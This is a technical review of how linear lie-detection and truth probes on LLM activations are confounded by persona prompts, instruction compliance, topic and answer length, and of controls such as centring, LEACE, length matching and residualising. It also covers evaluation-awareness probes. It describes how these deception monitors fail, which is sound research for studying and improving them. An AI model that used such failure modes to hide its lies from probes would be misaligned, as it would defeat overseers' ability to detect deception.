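Most published lie-detection probes are trained on more varied data than this game. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests them on role-play, using system prompts for 15 personas who reject basic facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther; five come from fiction, such as a wizard from Harry Potter; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions, using a short sentence for each answer, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses.

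Von Klinski and colleagues kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the claim fits the role. They justify this on safety grounds, since the user gets the same false information either way.

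In the original responses, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a persona prompt, so the prompt predicts the label perfectly. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both answers after the persona prompt, as though the model had just written them. For instance, after the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", the answer in one version is that the 1969 Moon landing was real, and in the other that the government staged it.

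They evaluated eight earlier linear probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the 15 personas. In the last column, both answers follow the assistant prompt instead.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Both under persona prompt | Both under assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
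| True and false facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Stories in which a character has a motive to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
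| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

The two steepest falls among the probes that had worked well are from 0.862 to 0.438 and from 0.901 to 0.328. Both probes were trained on data that used one instruction for honest examples and another for dishonest ones. The second is the Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the activation at the model's yes/no reply when asked whether its previous answer was a lie. *Did You Lie*, which introduced the method, also reports that lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did worse on models fine-tuned to lie than on models prompted to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, which gives true and false answers equal weight, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Reliance on the instruction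 could contribute to that drop, but fine-tuning also changes the model's activations.

The chat-format probe for facts and the DolusChat probe had both worked well earlier, and their scores changed little on Llama. Both were trained on true and false examples that followed the same kind of prompt, so the prompt could not predict the label. This fits the argument for controlling the prompt during training, though DolusChat was also by far the largest training set, with 129,776 responses. The results on other models are mixed. Under the shared persona prompt, the DolusChat probe scored 0.934 on Gemma 3 and 0.955 on Gemma 4, but the chat-format probe scored only 0.668 and 0.215.

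### A stress test and a balanced comparison

Placing both answers under the persona prompt removes one confound but reverses others. The false answer now follows the instruction, and the true answer violates it. The true answer should also be less likely, because the model produced the false one under that very prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test this, as they measured likelihood only under the original prompts, where the true answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs. A score of 0.328 under the shared prompt therefore shows that a probe fails when truth is negatively correlated with compliance and probably with likelihood. It does not measure how well the probe would do if both were unrelated to truth.

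Under the assistant prompt, the true answer complies and the false one does not, the reverse of the persona prompt, so the two sets of results form a crossed design. A probe that detected only compliance would score 1 under the assistant prompt and 0 under the persona prompt, for an average of 0.5. The Did-You-Lie probe averages 0.66, and the probe that fell to 0.438 averages 0.63. The chat-format probe averages 0.93 and DolusChat 0.94. The first two are weak but better than chance, so their failures under the persona prompt don't mean that they contain no information about truth. For catching lies during role-play, the lower of a probe's two scores is still the relevant one.

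The assistant-prompt results also rule out a simpler explanation for the falls, that inserting an answer the model would not have written disturbs its activations. Under the assistant prompt, too, the model would not have written half of the answers, yet seven of the nine earlier probes did better than under the persona prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to find out which cues the probes were using. In each, truth is inversely correlated with one suspected confound.

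For likelihood, the model sees a series of number questions in which false answers earn points, and most of the earlier replies are false. By the final question, the false answer is more likely than the true one in every example. The earlier probes scored between 0.399 and 1.000 on Llama. (Whether a truth probe should ignore likelihood at all is debatable, since training may make true answers more likely.)

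For persona belief, the system prompt describes someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the answer need not match this belief. This separates the persona's belief from any instruction to express it. The probes' scores ranged from 0.000 to 1.000, and three ranked every pair correctly.

To separate truth from compliance with instructions, the system prompt asks for a number in a particular type of bracket. The correct answer to 7 + 6 then appears in the wrong brackets, and an incorrect answer appears in the right ones. The required bracket type varies between examples, so the label can't be predicted from the shape alone. The earlier probes all scored below 0.4 except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 but had ranked most of the original persona answers backwards.

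These datasets reverse the confounds completely, so truth is still confounded with another feature. In the compliance test, every true answer breaks the format rule. A score near 0 shows that compliance, or a feature correlated with it, affects the probe's output more than truth does. A researcher could measure the two effects separately by including correct and incorrect numbers in both types of bracket under each instruction.

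Von Klinski and colleagues argue that the confounds explain at least part of the failures under the persona prompt. The pattern across probes only partly supports this. DolusChat had the lowest compliance score on Llama, 0.032, but was the steadiest of the well-performing earlier probes under the shared prompt. The chat-format probe scored 0.105 on compliance but 0.885 under the shared prompt. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Inside the model, obeying a rule about brackets may be quite different from staying in character. Von Klinski and colleagues take the Gemma 4 result as a sign that other confounds remain unidentified.

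The stronger evidence comes from their own probe, because they deliberately changed its training data. They started with the affirmative and negated facts from the chat-format probe and added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as always answering "No" when the correct answer was "Yes". The data include both answers, each labelled correct or incorrect. The model gave the instructed wrong answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two, so in these examples the wrong answer was both more likely and the one that followed the instruction.

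The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score on the personas is more informative, because no personas appeared in its training data. In a version restricted to the chat-format probe's cities and translations, adding the instructed wrong answers raised the AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. They also raised the persona-belief score from 0.791 to 1.000, although they did not target that confound. On Gemma 3, the full version scored 0.900 under the shared prompt, below DolusChat's 0.934, and only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard.

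## Subtracting topic averages from the activations

Centring controls confounds by adjusting the activations, whereas matched pairs and crossed designs do so through the choice of statements. The researcher averages the activations in each group, usually one topic, and subtracts that average from each activation in the group. This can help even when the statements are well matched, because statements about cities and statements about chemical elements have very different activations, and a probe trained on both has to distinguish true statements from false ones despite those differences.

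### A model with two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation x of a statement as

x ≈ m + t g + t n h.

Here m is the average activation of the statement's dataset. As in the previous section, t is 1 for true and −1 for false, and n is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The vectors g and h have the same dimension as x. The general truth direction is g, and h is what Bürger and colleagues call the polarity-sensitive truth direction. They keep affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets, so each m describes one topic in one polarity.

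In an affirmative dataset, the activations for true statements lie at m + g + h and those for false statements at m − g − h. In a negated dataset, true statements lie at m + g − h and false ones at m − g + h. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore learns roughly g + h, and the h part points the wrong way on negated statements, which explains the negation failures in the previous section.

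The model fits equally well if h instead marks closely associated words. For the city statements, t = a × n, where a indicates whether the two names are associated, so t × n = a.

Centring is straightforward when half of the statements in a dataset are true. The labels then average zero, the last two terms cancel in the average, and subtracting m leaves

x − m ≈ t (g + n h).

Subtracting the average removes every feature that is constant throughout the dataset, including the topic, the template and the word "not", but leaves features that vary, such as the name of the city.

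Statisticians do much the same thing with fixed effects. In a study of pupils from many schools, they give each school its own intercept, which absorbs whatever is constant about the school, so only comparisons between pupils at the same school affect the estimate. Subtracting each school's average from both the outcome and the predictor gives the same estimate. Bürger and colleagues subtract averages from the activations but not from the labels, which makes no difference as long as half the statements in each dataset are true.

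### Unequal label rates and topic offsets

Topic can distort a pooled score in two ways, which need different remedies. The first occurs when the share of true statements differs between topics, which is how the topic-only classifier in the earlier example reached a pooled AUROC of 0.80. The remedy is to balance the dataset by choosing statements so that the same share is true in every topic.

Topic averages still differ after balancing, but now they only add noise. Suppose a probe's score is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with 5 added on topic A and subtracted on topic B. True and false statements then score 6 and 4 on A, and −4 and −6 on B. The ranking is perfect within each topic, but every true statement on B scores below every false statement on A. If the topics are equally large, a quarter of all true–false pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and the pooled AUROC is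 0.75. Centring each topic removes the offsets and raises the AUROC to 1.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found this problem with scores that don't use a trained probe. One of them, the hidden score, measures how spread out a response's token activations are. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect numerical answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. For the largest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but only 0.57 on all three together.

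That is about what we would expect if the domains did not overlap. With three equally large domains, a third of the true-false pairs come from the same domain, where the AUROC averages 0.71. For the remaining pairs, the ranking would depend only on the domain offsets and would be right half the time, giving a combined AUROC of 0.57. The agreement is only approximate evidence, because each reported figure comes from whichever layer gave the best result.

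### When the average absorbs part of the truth signal

Centring causes problems if a researcher uses it to correct for unequal label rates. Suppose that 90% of the statements on a topic are true. The labels average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the topic's average activation is m + 0.8g, leaving h aside. Subtracting this average puts true statements at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 along g and false ones at −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. On a topic where 10% of the statements are true, the same subtraction puts true statements at 1.8 and false ones at −0.2.

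True and false statements on the same topic are still 2 units apart, so the within-group AUROC does not change. But a true statement from the first topic now scores only 0.4 above a false one from the second, whereas subtracting m itself would have left a gap of 2. With 100 statements on each topic, such pairs make up 90 × 90 = 8,100 of the 10,000 true-false pairs.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a paper on removing sensitive attributes from image data, He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this loss. The formula assumes that the scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 within each topic, it gives 0.63 for the 8,100 pairs, which lowers the pooled AUROC to about 0.69. Centring may remove inflation caused by topic, but in this case it makes the probe look much worse than it is.

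Topics whose statements are mostly true or mostly false also count for less in estimating the truth direction. If 90% of a topic's statements are true, its labels of 1 and −1 average 0.8. When the researcher centres the activations but not the labels, a least-squares fit to that topic finds a truth direction with only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its proper length.

If the data is labelled, it is better to subtract the midpoint between the topic's average true activation and its average false activation. Under the model, this midpoint equals m whatever the share of true statements. The estimate can still be noisy if the topic has only ten false statements, and the midpoint cannot be computed if the topic has none.

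### Results from the centred data

To find out how many truth directions there are, Bürger and colleagues centred the activations for six topics in both polarities. They then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately in each dataset, which gave 24 vectors. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. The first two components explained more than 60% of the variance and closely matched g and h, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In the raw activations, the same two components explained about 10%.

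Part of that increase comes from the averaging rather than the centring, because averaging also removed differences between individual statements. The 24 vectors also span at most 12 directions, because the true average in a centred, balanced dataset is the exact negative of the false one. The top two components would therefore explain at least 17% of the variance even if truth were represented completely differently in every dataset. The observed figure is far higher, but there could still be smaller directions that appear in only some topics.

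Bürger and colleagues used g to build a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) and compared it with other probes on topics left out of training. They also tested it on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
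| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference between true and false averages | 92.2% | 90.5% |

The probe in the bottom row uses no centring, yet it comes within about three points of TTPD on role-play, so the 15-point gap between TTPD and logistic regression there does not measure the benefit of centring. When each topic has equal numbers of true and false statements, its average appears on both sides of the difference and cancels, so this probe should find the same direction as g. The remaining gap probably comes from the threshold, which TTPD adjusts for polarity.

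Logistic regression fits the direction and the threshold together. Its direction transferred less well than g, with an AUROC on role-play of about 0.86 compared with about 1.00 for g. The accuracy of logistic regression also varied by about eight points between training runs.

The role-play test used only 104 responses, which one of the researchers picked by hand from 208 because they were clearly honest or clearly lies. Lying and having an incentive to lie nearly always occurred together. Only six honest responses followed a prompt with such an incentive, and TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average. A probe that detected only the incentive would have misclassified all six, but six responses are too few to show how much the incentive contributed to TTPD's accuracy.

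### Truth features specific to one topic

Centring removes whatever is constant within a topic, but a topic can also have its own feature that separates true from false. To look for such features, Bürger and colleagues removed the components along g and h from every activation. A linear probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, but a direction learned from what remained of the activations for affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics.

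In the model, this adds a term t f, with a different vector f for each topic. Subtracting the topic average can't remove the term, because it changes sign with the label, but combining topics weakens it. If six topics contribute equally and their features are unrelated and equally strong, the average of the six features is about 41% as long as each one (1/√6). If a single topic supplied 90% of the statements, its feature would keep about 90% of its length. Topics should therefore contribute equal numbers of statements, in addition to having half of their statements true.

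Such a feature could be a surface cue left in the dataset or a representation of truth specific to that topic. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, investigated this using Llama 3.3 70B and several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. They trained a probe on all the kinds together, projected out its direction and repeated the process, which produced several perpendicular directions that worked across all the kinds. After projecting out four of these, they trained new probes on one kind at a time. The new probes remained accurate on their own kind of truth but fell towards chance on the others.

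A surface cue in a dataset would produce the same pattern, so Ying and colleagues also added directions to the model's activations and measured the effect on its answers. The specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, which would be surprising if they were only artefacts of the datasets. The general direction, which centring and combining topics is designed to find, slightly worsened performance, so it may play little part in how the model chooses its answers.

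### Classifying a single new statement

A researcher may have no topic average to subtract for a new statement, either because its topic is unknown or because they have no other statements on that topic. The missing average doesn't affect how statements rank within a topic, but it does affect any true-or-false verdict.

One option is to average the activations over a batch of unlabelled statements on the same topic and subtract that average from each. This works well only if about half of the statements are true. If all of them are true, their centred scores fall around zero, and the probe calls about half of them false. Batches of answers from a model that is usually correct would be close to this extreme.

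*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a method for data without topic labels. It uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values. Averaging the two activations in a pair cancels the truth signal, and a clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by their averages. Within each group, the method normalises the two versions separately and trains a probe on the differences between them. Unequal label rates can cause the same problem here. If each pair has a "yes" version and a "no" version, and "yes" is correct for 90% of the pairs in a group, normalising the versions separately removes part of the truth signal.

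Bürger and colleagues instead learn a threshold that applies to every topic. They estimate g from centred activations, then measure each uncentred activation's position along g and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. A logistic regression on these two numbers classifies the statement as true or false.

This needs no average for the new statement, but it makes systematic errors on any topic whose average lies unusually far along g. City statements were one such topic. True and false statements separated perfectly along g (AUROC 1.0), yet TTPD misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 statements, which gave an accuracy of about 87%. All of the errors were false statements that it labelled true.

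Yeats and colleagues create a comparison group for each answer. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response and run all six altered versions through the model. The adjusted score is the number of standard deviations between the original's score and the average of the six. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC of the hidden score by 40 points, to 0.96. Even within multiplication, its best domain, the unadjusted score reached only 0.88, so the method must remove differences between questions as well as between domains. It requires extra runs of the model, and plausible wrong sentences are harder to generate than plausible wrong numbers.

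### Erasing the topic from an activation

Linear erasure can remove topic information from a new activation even when its topic is unknown. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method called least-squares concept erasure. It relies on the fact that linear classifiers can predict the topic no better than a constant guess exactly when every topic has the same average activation. If researchers know each activation's topic, centring erases topic information with the smallest possible change, provided they add back the overall average after subtracting the topic average.

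LEACE can be applied to activations without topic labels because it uses labelled training data to find the directions along which the topic averages differ. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the component along the directions it found, and reverses the rescaling. This changes the activations less than any other linear transformation that equalises the averages.

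With six topics, LEACE removes at most five directions. It also removes any truth information along those directions, whereas centring on balanced data would keep it. A topic missing from the training data can still shift the score, because it may differ from the others along a direction that LEACE did not remove.

Unequal label rates are a problem here too. He and colleagues prove that if group and label are associated, making the group averages equal must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave examples with the same label differing between groups. The earlier example showed the second outcome, with true statements at 0.2 on one topic and 1.8 on the other.

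Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the group differences that appear among examples with the same label and does not force the overall averages to match. They tested it on chest X-rays, where 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. A linear classifier for collapsed lungs lost performance under ordinary LEACE, and the task-conditional version recovered most of that loss. For a truth probe, the tube would correspond to the topic and the diagnosis to truth, but He and colleagues tested the method only on images.

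Checking that erasure worked requires new data, because a linear topic classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will have an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. A nonlinear classifier may identify the topic even on that data.

### How the two directions change across layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed LLaMA3-8B at layer 12. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the same procedure at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found that the shares of truth-related variance explained by g and h change with depth. At layer 7, h explained about 38% and g about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, h's share was falling and g's was larger.

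Probes trained on affirmative city statements show the effect of this change. From layer 4 onwards, they ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

The model predicts this sequence because affirmative statements separate along g + h and negated ones along g − h. These directions are nearly opposite when h is much longer than g, perpendicular when g and h are equally long, and nearly aligned when g is much longer. Marks and Tegmark observed the same progression in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

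Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, rather than a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues found a similar structure in several other models. But they chose the layer in each model by how well true and false statements separated, so they may have examined each one at a similar stage.

Poulis and colleagues also say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. Polarity alone is unlikely to explain h, because each dataset has only one polarity and centring removes it. Close association between the words fits the model better.

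The best layer also depends on the task. In the same study, probes for simple facts about cities reached nearly perfect scores in early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic improved much later. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Probes trained on the bare statements also had much lower AUROC on the prompted ones at some layers. Subtracting the new prompt's average activation would not have recovered that loss, because it shifts every score by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

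## Controlling for length

Length is harder to hold fixed than topic. If a dataset has six topics, a researcher can subtract the average for each one. But answers can run from five tokens to five hundred, and few have exactly the same length. Statements built from a template are about equally long, so the problem mainly affects probes for answers a model wrote freely. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false model output, reports that false responses tended to be longer than correct ones and simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate detectors.

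Longer answers should contain errors more often because they make more claims. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, 19% of answers with two claims would contain an error, compared with 79% of answers with 15 claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. For one model, the share of answers with unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

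### How length gets into the activations

A language model has to keep track of word order, so its activations carry information about position. A probe that reads the last token of each answer reads position 10 in a short answer and position 200 in a long one. If false answers are usually longer, the probe can score well by detecting late positions.

The length of an answer still affects its activations after mean pooling, which averages them over all of the answer's tokens. Each token supplies 10% of the average in a 10-token answer but 0.5% in a 200-token answer, so anything unusual about the opening tokens affects the average less as answers get longer. Averages over more tokens also vary less from one answer to the next.

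Researchers still have a good reason to use mean pooling. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect answers that their source documents do not support. In all 28 combinations of model and layer, mean pooling beat the single-token positions they tried by at least 0.070 AUROC.

### Graders that penalise long answers

Answer length can also affect the labels. When a model writes freely, researchers usually use an automatic grader to decide which answers are correct, and some graders score long answers differently. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They applied eight methods for predicting errors, including linear probes, to answers from four models on four question datasets, and evaluated the methods with seven graders. They also collected judgments from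 four people on each of 450 answers from one of the models.

ROUGE-L F1, a common grader, measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, counting words that appear in the same order in both. It combines recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/9, which gives an F1 of 0.2. Several of the studies that Santilli and colleagues surveyed count an answer as correct only if it scores above 0.5, so they would mark the longer answer wrong.

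Grading errors do little harm to comparisons between methods if they are unrelated to the scores being tested. Let A be a method's true AUROC, p the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(A − 0.5).

With p = q = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.82. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The formula no longer holds if both the grader's errors and the method's scores depend on length. A method that gives long answers lower scores then gets a higher AUROC for predicting the grader's mistakes.

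In the experiments, answer length by itself competed with the real methods when the grader used word overlap or sentence embeddings, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with the human annotators. The relative performance of probes changed markedly between graders. Probes are especially vulnerable to a grader's length bias because they learn from its labels. If the grader marks long answers wrong, the probe learns to detect long answers and then scores well when tested with the same grader.

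Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, argues that the words surrounding an answer cannot affect an exact-match grader's verdict, because the grader extracts only a number or an option letter and compares it with the reference. Althoubi acknowledges one exception, which is that on multiple-choice questions the grader marks any response it cannot match to an option as wrong, and those responses tend to be longer. For Gemma-3-12B on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, about 5% of responses were unmatchable, and being unmatchable had a correlation of 0.475 with length.

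Token limits create a similar exception on open-ended questions. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, 11% of Olmo-3-Think-7B's responses reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and the grader found no answer in 9%. A response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as wrong and is among the longest in the dataset.

Fair grading does not remove any real link between length and correctness. On the maths problems in MATH-500, where fewer than 1% of responses reached the length limit, Althoubi predicted correctness from length alone, treating shorter responses as more likely to be correct. This gave AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. A probe could therefore do very well on these labels by detecting length, even though the grader has no length bias.

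### Matching length histograms

One control is to give both classes the same distribution of lengths. The researcher divides the range into bins and, within each bin, draws the same number of examples from each class. If the bins are narrow, no function of length can separate the classes, whether it rises steadily or peaks in the middle.

A classifier that uses only length is a simple way to check whether length still predicts the label. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), such a classifier scored between 0.500 and 0.530 after matching, across eight combinations of model and dataset.

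Matching length doesn't remove other differences between the classes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed this with probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as a real request. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user prompts. Devbunova matched the two sets in 30 length bins, which left 1,076 prompts in each class, and trained a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

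Devbunova added two more sets of prompts to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. One contained user prompts that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The other contained opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which served as tests in a conversational format. The table gives the percentage of each set that the probe classified as tests.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
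|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications matched the prompt format almost perfectly, even though length could not have helped it during training. When the user prompts were rewritten in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to layout rather than tone.

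The second probe was trained on crossed data, in which format no longer predicted the label. Its results show that the activations contain enough information to sort the four sets correctly. They don't show that the probe detects evaluation in general, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and it may have learned to recognise each source. Length could have helped it do so, since Devbunova matched length only between the two original sets, and the dialogue openings are shorter.

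Matching also changes which examples remain. To match a median of 248 characters, Devbunova had to favour unusually long user prompts, which may differ from typical ones in content as well as length. Prompts with the same number of characters can also have different numbers of tokens, so matching characters only approximately matches the position of the final token.

### Padding the shorter prompts

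Padding keeps every example and adds filler to the shorter prompts until the token counts agree. It assumes that the filler affects the activations only by making the prompt longer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used padding to test a lie-detection score called residual rank, which needs no trained probe. The method arranges a text's activations in a matrix with one row per token and measures how much of the matrix lies outside its eight strongest directions:

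residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …).

The σs are the matrix's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and each measures the strength of one direction. The score is the average over layers. Length affects the score by construction, because a matrix with eight rows or fewer has at most eight nonzero singular values, so its residual rank is 0 regardless of the text's content.

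Nyoma compared honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 20 geographical facts. The honest prompts were short, direct questions, and the lie prompts were longer role-play instructions. Nyoma repeated "Note:" before the honest prompts until the token counts matched. This raised their average residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, so padding closed about a quarter of the gap. The AUROC stayed at 1.000 because every lie still scored above every honest answer.

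Nyoma concludes that the remaining gap reflects deception and not length. However, the padding equalised the number of tokens, not their variety. Copies of one word probably produce similar activations, which add few new directions to the matrix. A role-play instruction contains many different words, so it could have a higher residual rank even if the model answered truthfully. The role-play wording also still predicted the label perfectly, the same problem that von Klinski and colleagues found with persona prompts.

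Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to controlling the wording. The model played a game in which it had to either mislead the user or help a teammate, and the two prompts were nearly equal in length. The lies had the higher residual rank on all 24 facts tested with Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 tested with Phi-3-mini. But the instructions still differed, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of lying from the effect of the prompt. A role-play instruction of the same length that called for a true answer would help separate the two.

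### Comparing answers within length bands

A researcher can also leave the texts unchanged, group the answers by length, and compare true with false answers only within each group. This works if length varies little within each group and every group contains enough true and false answers.

Rathmayr and colleagues checked whether their probe relied on answer length. They gave the documents, question and answer to a model that had not written the answer, averaged its activations over the answer's tokens, and used logistic regression to predict whether the answer contained unsupported content. With Qwen2.5-14B as the reading model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When they split the answers into ten length bands and compared only answers in the same band, the probe's AUROC fell slightly, to 0.881.

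The conclusion that length accounts for little of the probe's ranking is reasonable for the dataset as a whole. But RAGTruth combines three tasks, and length matters much more in question answering, where length alone scored 0.712, than in summaries (0.515) or descriptions of structured data (0.482). A drop of 0.013 over all three tasks could therefore hide a larger drop on question answering.

Task differences also affected the probe's score more than length did. Its AUROC averaged 0.859 across the three tasks, 0.035 below its AUROC on the pooled answers. The share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 18% to 64% across tasks, and a length band can contain answers from all three.

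Grouping answers into wide length bands only partly controls for length. When *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* split the RAGTruth answers into fifths by length, the number of tokens still had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 within each fifth. If bands hold equal numbers of answers, those with the longest answers tend to be widest, because lengths vary most there. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the shortest quarter of responses ran from 51 to 89 characters and the longest from 174 to 853.

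Narrower bands reduce this variation but contain fewer examples. In that study, the longest tenth contained only 31 responses. The detector's AUROC on them was 0.865 ± 0.080, compared with 0.955 to 0.980 in the four quarters. The detector may be worse on very long responses, but 31 are too few to show by how much.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) sets a rule for this compromise. The method uses the smallest number of bands that keeps the rank correlation between score and length below 0.10 in every band, provided each band contains at least 25 true-false pairs. It then subtracts a straight-line fit to length within each band. The 25-pair minimum is lenient, since five true and five false answers are enough to meet it.

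### Residualising activations or scores

Residualising uses a regression to predict an activation or score from length, then subtracts the prediction. It needs no bands and discards no examples. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied it to a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct will solve a programming task. The probe reads the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written any code. The labels record whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 tasks passed that task's tests.

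For each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, Di Cicco used the training data to fit a straight line

xⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼL,

where xⱼ is the number in position j and L is the prompt's length in tokens. Di Cicco subtracted this prediction from the training and test activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Over 50 random splits of the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. Length alone scored 0.657.

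The new probe could give more weight to other features, such as difficulty, so the fall of 0.039 does not measure how much the original probe relied on length. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty.

Subtracting a straight-line fit on length can also leave length information in the activations. Suppose every true answer is 100 tokens long, while half the false answers are 50 tokens long and half are 150. Suppose also that one number in the activation is 0 for the 100-token answers and 1 for the others. The best-fitting line is flat because the values at 50 and 150 tokens are equal, so subtracting it shifts every value by the same amount. A probe could still use length to separate true from false perfectly. Ranking the answers by length would give an AUROC of 0.5, so a simple length baseline would not reveal the problem.

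Di Cicco looked for such patterns by training a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network on prompt length alone. All three can fit curves, but none scored above 0.657. A probe that used only the remaining length information should not do much better, so length alone is very unlikely to explain the score of 0.842. Length could still contribute when combined with other features.

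The opposite risk is that residualising removes part of the truth signal. This can happen when answers are longer because they are wrong, for instance if the model hedges when it lacks the answer. The table shows four answers and a score that depends only on truth.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Original score | Residualised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| True | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| False | 15 | −1 | −1 |
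| False | 25 | −1 | 0 |

The best-fitting straight line for the original scores against length falls by 0.1 per token. Subtracting this line from the scores lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.875, even though the scores were not based on length. Centring topics that have unequal shares of true statements can lower the AUROC for the same reason.

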